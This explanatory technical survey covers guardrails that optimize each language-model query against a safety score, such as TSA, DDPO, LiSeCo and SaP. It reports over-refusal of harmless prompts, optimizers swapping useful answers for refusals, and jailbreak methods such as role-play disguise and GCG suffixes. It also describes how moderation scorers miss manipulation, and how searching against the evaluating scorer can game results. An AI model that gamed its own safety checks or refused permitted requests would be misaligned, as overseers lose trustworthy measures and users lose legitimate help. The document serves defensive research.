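# Optimizing each query against a safety score at run time

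## What a per-query safety optimizer does

A per-query safety optimizer is a guardrail that tries to improve a safety score for each input to a language model, without retraining the model. The score comes from a classifier, cost model or judge, and estimates how harmful or policy-breaking a text or internal state is. An ordinary guardrail uses the score once, to accept or block a response, while an optimizer searches for a change that improves it. Some earlier defences for image classifiers also adjusted each input at test time.

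Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a novelist whose villain sends a phishing email, and asks for the email in full. The model drafts a story that includes a working email. Before the user sees it, a classifier rates the draft's harm at 0.85, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very harmful). The guardrail changes something in the process, and the model drafts again. The new draft shows the villain at the keyboard but leaves out the text of the email. It scores 0.05, below the guardrail's stopping threshold of 0.1, so the loop ends and the user gets this draft. The two scores are illustrative, but the loop and the threshold come from Saglam and Kalogerias's *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026). If no version scores below 0.1 within ten rounds, their procedure returns the best one it has found.

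The guardrail responds to the draft, and no step in the loop judges whether the user meant harm. The model still writes the replacement, which may be a refusal or harmless help. If the first draft had scored below 0.1, the user would have received it unchanged.

### What a guardrail can change

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding, so a prompt of $T$ tokens becomes a table with $T$ rows. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, each row holds 4,096 numbers. The model passes this table through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and each layer computes a new vector of activations, the hidden state, at every token position. From the last hidden state, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary and converts these logits into probabilities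 for the next token. Decoding turns the probabilities into text. It can always take the most likely token or draw one at random. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

A guardrail can intervene at four points. It can alter the prompt's embeddings before generation starts, so that the model receives slightly different vectors for the same words. It can alter hidden states during generation, which researchers call steering. It can alter the choice of the next token by making some continuations more likely and others less so. Or it can leave generation unchanged, sample $N$ complete responses and return the one with the best score, which is called Best-of-N. *PromptCD* (2026) sorts test-time methods by whether they act on the prompt, internal representations or token logits. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi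 and colleagues, 2026) separates token-level methods from methods that choose among complete responses.

The four differ in the access they require. Anyone who can sample from a model can choose among its responses, but operators can change embeddings or hidden states only in a model they run themselves, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

### The general form

Most of these methods are variations on one problem: find the change that makes the response least harmful while staying close to what the model would have done anyway. In symbols,

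$$\min_{u}\; H(x, y_u) + \beta\, D(u, u_0).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $u$ is whatever the guardrail can change, $u_0$ is the value of $u$ in the unmodified model, and $y_u$ is the resulting response. $H$ is a safety score, where higher means more harmful. $D$ measures distance from the unmodified model, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to distance relative to harm.

The second term is there because useless replies, such as a blank page or a string of random letters, can satisfy the first. Also, $H$ is a learned score that matches real harm imperfectly, so pushing it too hard can backfire.

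How a method measures distance depends on what it changes. Saglam and Kalogerias compare the directions of the altered and original embeddings, and pull the altered ones back if they diverge too far. Chittepu and colleagues work with probabilities over responses, so they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which is the unmodified model that generates the candidate text. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Best-of-N can omit the distance term because the reference model generated every candidate.

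One can also turn the problem round. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, look for the smallest change to a hidden state that brings it inside a region their classifier counts as safe:

$$\min_{h}\; \lVert h_0 - h \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to } h \text{ lying in the safe region},$$

where $h_0$ is the hidden state the model computed and the bars add up the absolute changes in its coordinates. If $h_0$ is already inside, the smallest change is no change, and the model's next token stands. This is an attractive property, but it is a property of hidden states. A small move there can turn a compliant answer into a refusal (that is the point of making it), so closeness in $u$ is no promise that the text will be similar.

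### Where the score comes from

The most familiar score comes from a moderation classifier. Saglam and Kalogerias use OpenAI's Moderation API, which returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. They take the highest: $h(y) = \max_c s_c(y)$, where $s_c(y)$ is the score of response $y$ in category $c$. A draft with 0.85 for illicit activity and lower numbers in every other category therefore scores 0.85. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), classifiers of this type learn from thousands of labelled examples and are not given the policy behind the labels. They infer the policy from what the examples have in common, and can infer it wrongly.

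Cost models come from methods for training language models. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trained a cost model on people's judgements of which response in a pair was less harmful and whether each response was safe or unsafe. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful responses. The paper also trained a separate reward model on judgements of helpfulness. Because the two scores are separate, a guardrail can limit harm without anyone first deciding how much helpfulness would justify a given amount of harm.

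A third kind of score skips the text and reads the model's hidden states. The simplest version is the linear probe, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives as

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j.$$

The probe multiplies the hidden state $x_j$ at each of $n$ positions by a learned weight vector $w$ and averages the results. Chen and colleagues set several linear limits, and a state counts as safe only if it meets all of them. Such classifiers add little computation because the model computes the hidden states anyway, but they have to be retrained for each new model.

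None of this helps much with a sentence that has only just begun. "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, therefore define the harm of a partial response as the expected harm of its likely continuations:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,O(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, \tilde{y})\,\big],$$

where $y_{\le t}$ is the text so far, $\tilde{y}$ is a possible continuation, $\Vert$ joins the two, and $O$ is a judge that scores the completed response from 0 to 1, with 1 the most harmful. To train their predictor, StreamGuard, they had four models write four continuations each for a given opening, scored all sixteen with another guard model and averaged. If twelve of the sixteen scored 1 and the others 0, the target would be 0.75. On 813 unsafe responses, StreamGuard raised the alarm by the end of the sentence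 where the harm began in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9%. A rival that looks for harm already on the page managed 89.9% and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard only monitors, but a forecast of this kind is just what a guardrail needs when it has to choose the next token. The forecast does inherit the blind spots of the guard model that scored the continuations.

Finally, a language model can judge a response against a policy written in plain words. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a text, reasons about them and returns a verdict, so an operator can change the rules without any training. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. *LPG* (2026) reports that guard models that reason in explicit steps ran more than ten times slower than its own compressed alternative. That slowness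 is a problem even for a filter, which needs one verdict, and a worse problem for an optimizer, which may need dozens per query.

Whether a score suits a given search also depends on whether it can rate unfinished text and whether it supplies a gradient, the direction in which a small change would raise the score fastest. Gradients pass easily through a classifier that reads hidden states but poorly through one that reads text, because the model picks discrete tokens before the classifier reads them. A classifier behind a company's interface returns only its outputs, so it supplies no gradient. A high score means harmful in every row of this table.

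| Kind of score | Text it can rate | What the search has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier | Usually finished responses; streaming versions rate each token | Outputs only |
| Cost model | Finished responses; some also rate partial ones | Outputs only, in most uses |
| Classifier on hidden states | Partial or finished | Gradients, given access to the model's internals |
| Predictor of future harm | Partial | Outputs; gradients if it reads hidden states |
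| Judge with a written policy | Usually finished responses | A verdict, often without a fine-grained number |

A search can work without gradients by trying several changes and keeping those that lower the score, though this requires extra drafts. A yes-or-no verdict is enough for discarding finished responses, but it is harder to use in a search because it doesn't show which small change would help.

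### Minimizing, trading and limiting

Saglam and Kalogerias's guardrail minimizes the harm score, stopping once it passes the threshold. The objective does not include helpfulness, so a useless harmless answer counts as just as good as a useful one.

Chittepu and colleagues instead trade harm against helpfulness. They rank responses by

$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y),$$

where $r$ is the reward (high means helpful), $c$ is the cost (high means harmful) and $\lambda$ is the price of harm. Take an answer with reward 3 and cost 2, and another with reward 2 and cost 0. At any price below 0.5 the first wins, and above 0.5 the second does. Operators usually set this price by hand. Chittepu and colleagues calibrate it on a small set of prompts so that the expected cost stays within a budget. For methods that choose among complete responses, the calibrated price corresponds to the solution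 of that problem. For token-by-token methods it is a heuristic. Even in the better case the budget applies to an average. If zero is the limit, one response with cost 3 and another with cost −3 satisfy it together, though the first may be seriously harmful.

A stricter approach enforces a limit on each response. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give every response a harm budget $d$ and track what remains of it:

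$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - C_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d,$$

where $z_t$ is the balance, $C_t \ge 0$ is the harm cost of the latest token and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$ and a budget of 1, costs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 leave balances of 0.7, 0.2 and −0.2. Once the balance reaches zero, the response incurs a penalty that is infinite in the theory and merely very large in practice, so the search should abandon it. Ji and colleagues chose this over a price like $\lambda$ for two reasons. Standard ways of solving the priced problem need gradients through the language model, and a tunable price makes it hard to maximize reward while always respecting the limit.

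The theory guarantees safety "almost surely", meaning with a probability approaching one, but only safety as measured by the cost function. If a harmful response is phrased so that the cost model gives it zero at every step, the balance never changes and the response is accepted. A more careful search cannot prevent this kind of error, called a false acceptance.

### How fixed guardrails differ

A filter can use the same scores as an optimizer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production-grade filter from Anthropic in which a linear probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage. In a trial run on production traffic it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so few users would notice it. An optimizer that rewrites responses has to justify its extra computation compared with such a filter. Its advantage is that it can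 give the novelist the harmless version of the story, which a filter cannot do.

A fixed safety prompt, an instruction that the operator places before every conversation, changes what the model writes for every user, including those with harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones (how to gut a fish, for instance) and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Adding a guardrail prompt to a small model from Mistral made unsafe answers rarer but raised full refusals of the safe prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%.

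Fixed steering vectors have a similar problem. The operator computes a vector $w$ in advance and adds it to the hidden state at a chosen layer, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$, as in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026). Neither $w$ nor the strength $\alpha$ depends on the query. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) examined 67 behaviours in three open models and found that steering one behaviour commonly shifts others. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reduces these side effects by choosing, among the changes that achieve the desired effect, the one expected to disturb other features least. This method keeps the distance term of the general formula but uses a target direction in place of a harm score. AdaSteer, one of the methods Saglam and Kalogerias test against, varies the steering strength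 with each input, but it computes the strength from a map fitted in advance instead of searching for it.

Search alone does not make a method a per-query optimizer either. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tried 48 combinations of safety prompts and filter modes around a frozen model. An automated search found settings about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time. But the search runs before deployment, and every query then gets the same settings. The method of Chittepu and colleagues also fixes its weight $\lambda$ in advance, but it chooses a response afresh for each query, so it counts as a per-query optimizer.

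### The benchmarks

The three test sets that recur in this literature are XSTest, HarmBench and WildJailbreak. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. It measures attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that get a response judged harmful. WildJailbreak, introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), has 262,000 prompt-response pairs covering direct and disguised requests, with harmful and benign examples of each.

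Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers had evaluated their methods on the same metric the methods optimized, and warned that this invites gaming. Their warning was about attacks, but it applies equally to a guardrail designed to lower a score. Saglam and Kalogerias report their results in scores and flags from the same Moderation API that their procedure queries. Abdulkadir used one classifier as both filter and judge, and lists this as a limitation because any harm the classifier fails to detect gets through the filter and is also missed by the measured success rate.

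## Adjusting the prompt's embeddings

A per-query safety optimizer can change four things, of which the prompt's embeddings come first in the process. Saglam and Kalogerias adjust them in a loop called Test-Time Safety Alignment (TSA), which removed the phishing email from the novelist's story. Whenever the highest of the 13 scores from OpenAI's moderation service is 0.1 or more, TSA shifts the embeddings and the model writes a new draft. The main difficulty is working out which direction to shift the embeddings.

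### Finding a direction from scores alone

Let $X$ be the prompt's embedding table, with $T$ rows of $d$ numbers each. Let $f(X)$ be the model's response and $h$ the worst category score, where high means harmful. TSA tries to lower

$$\Phi(X) = h(f(X)).$$

The usual way to lower a function is to step against its gradient, but the moderation service supplies none, and working backwards through a whole generated response would cost too much in any case. TSA therefore estimates the gradient by trial, a technique called zeroth-order optimization because it uses a function's values and none of its derivatives. TSA adds random noise to the embeddings, has the model answer the noisy prompt, and checks whether the score went up or down. It does this $N$ times with fresh noise and averages the results:

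$$g_k = \frac{1}{\mu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i\, U_i.$$

Here $X_k$ is the table after $k$ steps, and $U_i$ is a table of the same shape filled with draws from a standard normal distribution. Trial $i$ adds the noise $\mu U_i$ to $X_k$, where $\mu$ sets the scale, and changes the score by $\Delta_i = \Phi(X_k + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X_k)$. Each term in the sum is a random direction weighted by that change.

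For example, suppose the table is just a single number, the current draft scores 0.80, and $\mu$ is 0.05. A perturbation of $+1$ raises the number by 0.05, and the new draft scores 0.78. The estimate is $(0.78 - 0.80)/0.05 \times (+1) = -0.4$. A perturbation of $-1$ gives a draft that scores 0.83, so the estimate is $(0.83 - 0.80)/0.05 \times (-1) = -0.6$. The mean is $-0.5$, so the score falls as the number rises. Descent subtracts the gradient, so it increases the number.

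The update rule is

$$X_{k+1} = X_k - \eta\, \frac{g_k}{\lVert g_k \rVert_2},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Dividing by the length of the estimate keeps its direction and discards its size. In the example, $-0.5$ becomes $-1$ and the number rises by exactly $\eta$, just as it would have with a mean of $-0.05$ or $-5$. Raw estimates vary so much from prompt to prompt that no single step size would suit them all.

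After each step, TSA pulls the table back if its cosine similarity with the original has dropped below 0.2. This constraint is loose, since it allows the table to turn by about 78 degrees. Saglam and Kalogerias use $N = 8$ for every model, so a full round takes nine drafts and nine calls to the moderation service. A prompt whose first draft passes needs only one of each.

The estimator comes from Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny. On average it equals the gradient of a smoothed score, $\Phi_\mu(X) = \mathbb{E}_U[\Phi(X + \mu U)]$, which is the original score averaged over the noise. If the original score is smooth enough, the two gradients differ by at most $C\mu L(Td)^{3/2}$, where $C$ is a constant and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. Nobody can check this smoothness condition by querying the model, and strictly speaking it fails here, because taking the worst of 13 scores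 creates a kink wherever one category overtakes another. Saglam and Kalogerias respond that in their experiments the worst category stayed the same throughout each search. A bigger concern is that the score may jump, because changing one early token can turn an answer into a refusal. The smoothed score has no jumps, but its gradient may then poorly predict how a small step changes the original score.

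### Results on five models

Saglam and Kalogerias tested five instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 20 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each model gave three 128-token responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, which makes it nearly always pick the most likely token. The main test used 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, all disguised by role play or similar tricks.

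| Model | Prompts flagged, undefended | Prompts flagged with TSA | Average rounds of search | Highest score with TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.098 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (4B) | 126 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 | 59 | 5.7 | 0.844 |

The averages cover only the prompts that entered the search, which for Llama were 218 of the 2,000. On 400 undisguised harmful requests from HarmBench, TSA again left no flagged responses on the four larger models and cut Gemma's from 42 to 14.

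The zeros are less surprising than they look because TSA keeps going until a draft scores below 0.1. A successful search therefore ends in an unflagged response almost by definition, and the highest remaining scores are right at the threshold. The experiment does show that the search nearly always succeeds on four of the models, usually within a step or two.

The paper also tested three rival defences on Llama with the same 2,000 prompts. SmoothLLM, which scrambles characters in copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses, left 122 flagged. AdaSteer left 85. RESTA, which adds random noise to the embeddings of ten copies and also takes a vote, left 199. But none of the three uses the moderation service, while TSA can keep drafting until the service returns a low enough score. A fairer baseline would sample as many drafts from the unmodified model and return the lowest-scoring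 one. The paper doesn't include one, so its results can't show how much of TSA's lead comes from adjusting embeddings and how much from access to the score.

### Why the words stay the same

You can turn altered embeddings back into text by replacing each one with the vocabulary token whose vector is nearest. When Saglam and Kalogerias did this, they recovered the original prompt every time.

The TSA paper gives a geometric explanation for why the adjusted embeddings stay closest to their original tokens. A vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens, which is very few points for a space of 1,152 or more dimensions. Each token is therefore the nearest one throughout a large region around it, and TSA's steps are too short to leave that region. The transformer still responds to the shift because it never rounds its input to the nearest token. Small differences in the first layer pass through the later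 ones and can change which response is most likely.

TSA appears to take very small steps within the area it surveys with noise. For Llama, the average prompt in the harmful set has 142 tokens, which makes a table of about 580,000 numbers. The step size is 1.3. If that is the length of the step over the whole table, as the pseudocode suggests, each token's vector moves by about 0.11. The noise moves each vector by about 6.4, nearly sixty times as far.

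Eight trials also give little information about the best direction among 580,000 dimensions. If the score changed linearly with the embeddings, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be roughly $\sqrt{8/580{,}000}$, or 0.004, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet TSA works, and on Llama the results are nearly the same with one trial per round as with 32. Saglam and Kalogerias infer that the prompts entering the search lie near a broad safe region, so the search will reach it even by following a crude direction.

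If that is right, the direction of the steps may hardly matter. The paper lacks the obvious control, which is to take random steps of the same length and keep any that lower the score. RESTA's weak results suggest that noise alone isn't enough, but RESTA follows the majority of its noisy copies rather than choosing the safest one. More trials per round helped Gemma slightly, which is some evidence that the gradient matters.

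### Dependence on existing safety training

Saglam and Kalogerias write that TSA "amplifies existing safety alignment; it does not fully substitute for it." A safety-trained model tends either to refuse a dangerous request or to comply in full, with little in between. On this account, when a disguised prompt gets the model to comply, a small shift in the prompt's embeddings is enough to bring back the refusal. TSA searches near the original embeddings for a safer response that the model can already produce, without adding to the model's knowledge of what is harmful.

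Success did not simply follow model size. Llama, with 8 billion parameters, needed one round on average, while Qwen, with 14 billion, needed two. Gemma often failed. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that Gemma's safety training may be too thin, but also that its shorter embeddings may leave too little room to search. The experiment can't separate these explanations because Gemma has the shortest embeddings of the five models. Running TSA on one model before and after safety training would separate them.

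Saglam and Kalogerias had earlier used the same estimator on models with no safety training, in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026). The task was to continue a piece of text for 20 tokens, and the score was toxicity, as rated by Google's Perspective service. With GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, the share of prompts that produced a toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. The method can therefore work without safety training, but it needs an acceptable response somewhere near the prompt. A half-finished sentence has many polite continuations, whereas the nearest acceptable response to a request for bomb-making instructions may be a refusal that the model could only have learned from safety training.

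Saglam and Kalogerias also tried reversing the search to make responses more harmful. They report that this failed, but give no figures. They take the failure as a sign that safety training makes the area around a prompt's embeddings hard to exploit with small random probes.

### One service as both objective and judge

The same moderation service guides TSA's search and supplies the flag counts in the table above. If it gives a harmful draft a low score, the search ends and the draft counts as a success. A second judge could catch such cases, but the appendix reports no results from one.

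The detoxification paper did make this check. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledged that their method had access during its search to Perspective, the scorer later used to evaluate it, so they scored the same texts again with a separate classifier, Detoxify. On GPT-2 Large, the average worst-case toxicity under Perspective was 0.156 for their method and 0.209 for RAD, a rival that reweights the next token. Under Detoxify the figures were 0.114 and 0.121, so most of the lead disappeared. On Qwen3-4B a large lead remained, 0.091 against 0.237. The improvement therefore persisted under a second scorer, but Perspective's scores could overstate the margin over a rival. The safety paper may have the same problem, and harm, as it defines it, is harder to score than rude language.

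*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) independently tested 23 moderation systems on 1,000 harmful responses and 300 harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 69.9% of the harmful responses and 0.7% of the harmless ones. It caught 93% of responses about physical harm, but only 40% in a category that includes taking credit for a colleague's work and 32% of those that helped someone manipulate another person. Part of the reason is that the categories in OpenAI's guide to the service cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but not manipulation. A response that coaches a user to wear down a partner's confidence could score near zero in all 13 categories, and TSA would return it as the first draft without starting a search.

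A count of zero flagged responses doesn't show that none were harmful. The 30% figure doesn't establish what share of harmful responses TSA misses, though, because WildJailbreak has a different mix of harms, and a limit of 0.1 may be stricter than the undisclosed thresholds behind the service's flags.

The service can also mistakenly flag refusals as harmful. OpenAI's guide warns that this can happen when a refusal discusses harmful content, and Saglam and Kalogerias say that a refusal that repeats the request scores high. Some of Llama's 218 flagged prompts may therefore have produced refusals before TSA was applied, in which case TSA only replaced one refusal with another for those prompts.

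According to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI calibrated the scores to reflect how likely content is to match a category, so they don't measure how bad a response is. A drop from 0.85 to 0.05 means that the classifier rates the text as much less likely to match the category, but the text may not be less dangerous. The 0.1 threshold is based on a developer's blog post. According to OpenAI's guide, the company plans to keep upgrading the model, and rules that use its scores may need recalibrating. An operator who relies on TSA would have to recheck the threshold after each upgrade.

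Saglam and Kalogerias argue that scoring 128 tokens of a response is enough because any harmful passage within them will raise the score. That is reasonable for a response that gets straight to the point, but a role-play response may spend its first 128 tokens setting the scene, and the score then doesn't cover what follows. Scoring complete responses would close this gap but would require longer drafts in every round.

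### Whether harmless requests still get useful answers

To check whether TSA harms ordinary use, Saglam and Kalogerias ran it on 210 WildJailbreak prompts that look like attacks but ask for nothing harmful. Moderation scores did not rise for any model, and Llama's average fell from 0.017 to 0.009. They conclude that TSA leaves safe responses intact.

That is surely true for most of these prompts, because TSA doesn't change a first draft that scores below 0.1, and the median score on this set was 0.006 or lower for every model. It is less certain for harmless prompts whose drafts score above the threshold. Llama's highest score was 0.356. TSA redrafts these responses until the score drops, and a refusal can lower the score as well as a better answer can. If the novelist's harmless scene scored 0.2, the writer might get a gentler scene or a polite refusal, and this test would count either as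 a success. The appendix has no measure of helpfulness and no count of refusals.

*SafeTune* (2026) found that a model's more harmful responses tended to be more relevant to the prompt, so a search that minimizes only harm can lower the harm score by making responses drift off topic. *SafeTune* avoids this by searching for model configurations that do well on both harm and relevance. On a very small Qwen model, it reduced harm and increased relevance at once, so the two goals can be compatible if the objective includes both.

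The detoxification paper did measure fluency, using perplexity, which is lower when a larger model finds the text more predictable. On GPT-2 Large, perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.53 with the method applied, a modest loss of fluency. At a temperature of 1.0, where responses vary more, it rose from 7.66 to 13.98. The method also needed more computation at that temperature, because it had to average several responses per trial to get a usable estimate. A similar measurement for TSA would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the responses were still helpful, since a refusal can be perfectly fluent.

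### Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization

In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a small network that produces a defensive vector for each prompt, and leave the language model's own weights unchanged. Despite its name, Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO) differs from TSA in that it does all of its optimizing before deployment.

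The preparation begins with choosing a layer. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, take the hidden state at each prompt's last token, and pick the layer where the two groups are least alike. In the five models they tested it lay between 62% and 81% of the way through. They then train the network, which has two layers and 512 hidden units, to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{harmful}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + \lambda_{\text{benign}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}.$$

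The first loss is small when the model answers a harmful prompt with a fixed refusal, and the second is small when it answers a harmless prompt helpfully. The two $\lambda$ values set the weight of each loss. The training set included 50 jailbreak prompts, some written by people and some generated by GCG, an automated attack that appends an optimized string of characters to the request.

When a query arrives, the network takes the hidden state of the last prompt token at the chosen layer as input and outputs one vector. The later layers process this vector as an extra token, and the model reuses it for the whole response. DDPO adapts to each query, as AdaSteer does, but it isn't a per-query safety optimizer because it doesn't search. It has no score to improve, no second draft and no stopping rule.

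DDPO still performs well. Obidov and colleagues tested it on nine types of attack, seven of them absent from training, with 230 new prompts for each. The average attack success rate fell from 71.2% to 1.0% on OpenChat, a weakly protected model, from 35.4% to 0.7% on Vicuna, and from 6.8% to 0.8% on Llama 3. However, the success rate of undisguised harmful requests on Llama 3 rose from 1.3% to 2.6%. DDPO probably succeeded on OpenChat and Vicuna, while TSA struggled on Gemma, because DDPO's training includes refusals as targets. It can therefore teach the model when to refuse, whereas TSA relies on the model already being able to.

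Obidov and colleagues also ran a kind of usefulness test that TSA lacks, using 500 harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as one from a student who "bombed" a test and wants help apologizing to a professor. The share of prompts that got a helpful answer rose from 69.4% to 93.2% on Llama 2, which tends to refuse harmless requests, and fell from 96.5% to 95.6% on OpenChat. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, dropped by no more than two points on any model.

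To test whether adapting to the query mattered, they trained a single fixed vector on the same data and inserted it at the same layer. Attacks then succeeded 47.2% of the time on Vicuna and 79.3% on OpenChat, more often than with no defence. One vector apparently can't serve both training goals, refusing some prompts and helping with others. So the benefit comes from treating each query differently, but a network trained in advance can do this in a single pass.

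A search requires extra drafts but makes it easier to change the definition of harm. An operator can do this in TSA by replacing the scorer, while DDPO needs new examples and another round of training. Which method protects better is unknown, because the two papers test different models and measure success differently.

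## Correcting hidden states during generation

TSA can only estimate its direction, and it needs a draft to do so. A classifier that reads hidden states avoids both problems. It can rate the model's state at every token, and its gradient shows which way the state would have to move to become safer. A guardrail can therefore intervene partway through a response. In the novelist's story, it could intervene when the villain sits down at the keyboard, just before the model writes the email.

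To train such a classifier, researchers collect responses from the model, label each one safe or unsafe, and record the hidden state at every token. The classifier divides the space of hidden states with a boundary, and states on one side count as safe. When a state falls on the unsafe side, the guardrail replaces it with a nearby safe state, and the model continues from there. Researchers have tried boundaries of several shapes, and the shape largely determines how hard it is to find the nearest safe state.

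### From a value function to a boundary

RE-Control, which Lingkai Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, had no boundary. Its aim was to raise a response's reward, whatever the reward measured. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) gives the method as

$$y_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big(W(z_t + u_t) + c\big),$$

where $z_t$ is the last hidden state before the model picks token $y_t$, $W$ and $c$ are the model's own parameters for turning that state into logits, and $u_t$ is the correction. A separate network, the value function, estimates from the hidden state how much reward the finished response will earn (high means good). RE-Control finds $u_t$ by taking gradient steps that raise this estimate. Kong and colleagues drew on 349,000 prompts to train the value function. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps the same network and the same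 gradient edits, and adds training losses that compare the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses.

A value function is awkward to use for safety because it doesn't define when a state is good enough. The operator sets the size and number of gradient steps, which determine how far each state moves, including states that needed no correction.

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, set a limit instead. LiSeCo, short for Linear Semantic Control, trains a linear probe at each layer to estimate the probability that a text is toxic. The probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a vector of learned weights and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The operator chooses the highest acceptable probability $p$, and LiSeCo looks for the shortest correction $\theta$ that respects it:

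$$\min_{\theta}\; \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } \sigma\big(w\cdot(x+\theta)\big) \le p.$$

The boundary of a linear probe is flat, so the shortest way to it is a straight line at right angles. That gives a formula for the answer. If the probe's reading is above $p$,

$$\theta = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\; w,$$

and otherwise $\theta$ is zero. Take $w = (3, 4)$, $x = (2, -1)$ and $p = 0.5$. Then $w \cdot x = 2$, which the probe reads as an 88% chance of toxicity. The logarithm is zero, so $\theta = -\tfrac{2}{25}(3,4) = (-0.24, -0.32)$. At the corrected state $w \cdot x$ is 0 and the reading is exactly 50%. No gradient steps are necessary because the formula already solves the search problem.

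LiSeCo solves for each layer's correction separately. A change at one layer affects every later layer, so the best set of corrections would account for all layers together, but Cheng and Amo Alonso found that problem intractable.

They guarantee that the corrected state satisfies the probe, but not that the text will be inoffensive, which they say would require further rigid assumptions. Their probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity and 80% for sentiment on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They report that toxicity fell predictably as they lowered $p$, with little loss of fluency. But the toxicity classifier that scored the final texts had also labelled the probes' training data, so the evaluation, as with TSA, was not independent.

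### Several flat boundaries

A single flat boundary is a crude picture of harm, which comes in many kinds. SaP (Safety Polytope), the method of Chen and colleagues, uses several, and the safe region is the many-sided shape that they enclose. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), a follow-up, writes it as

$$S = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \{\, z : \varphi_k^{\top} z \le \xi_k \,\}, \qquad z = g(h).$$

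Here $g$ is a learned encoder that turns the hidden state $h$ into a longer list of features (16,384 in SaP), $\varphi_k$ is the direction of the $k$-th face, and $\xi_k$ is its limit. Chen and colleagues trained the faces on safe and unsafe labels alone, without naming any category of harm. Some faces still specialized, with one reacting strongly to kidnapping and another to bullying.

The encoder bends the space, so LiSeCo's formula no longer applies. SaP takes 100 gradient steps at each unsafe token on a loss whose main terms are

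$$\lVert h_0 - h\rVert_1 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\varphi_k^{\top} g(h) - \xi_k\big]_+,$$

where $h_0$ is the original state and the bracket counts a violated limit as positive and a satisfied one as zero. This is a penalty, so the final state may still lie slightly outside the region. The full loss has another term that rewards going deeper inside. Chen and colleagues switched it off for Ministral-8B but gave it a weight of 5,000 for Qwen2-1.5B, where "smallest change" is a generous description of what SaP computes.

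Their best argument for correcting states is a comparison with blocking. They used the same classifier to force the word "Sorry" whenever it rated a token unsafe. On Ministral-8B this stopped nearly every attack, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, compared with 63.3% under SaP's corrections. The classifier evidently raised many false alarms. A false alarm ruins the answer if it triggers a refusal, but may do no damage if it triggers only a small correction.

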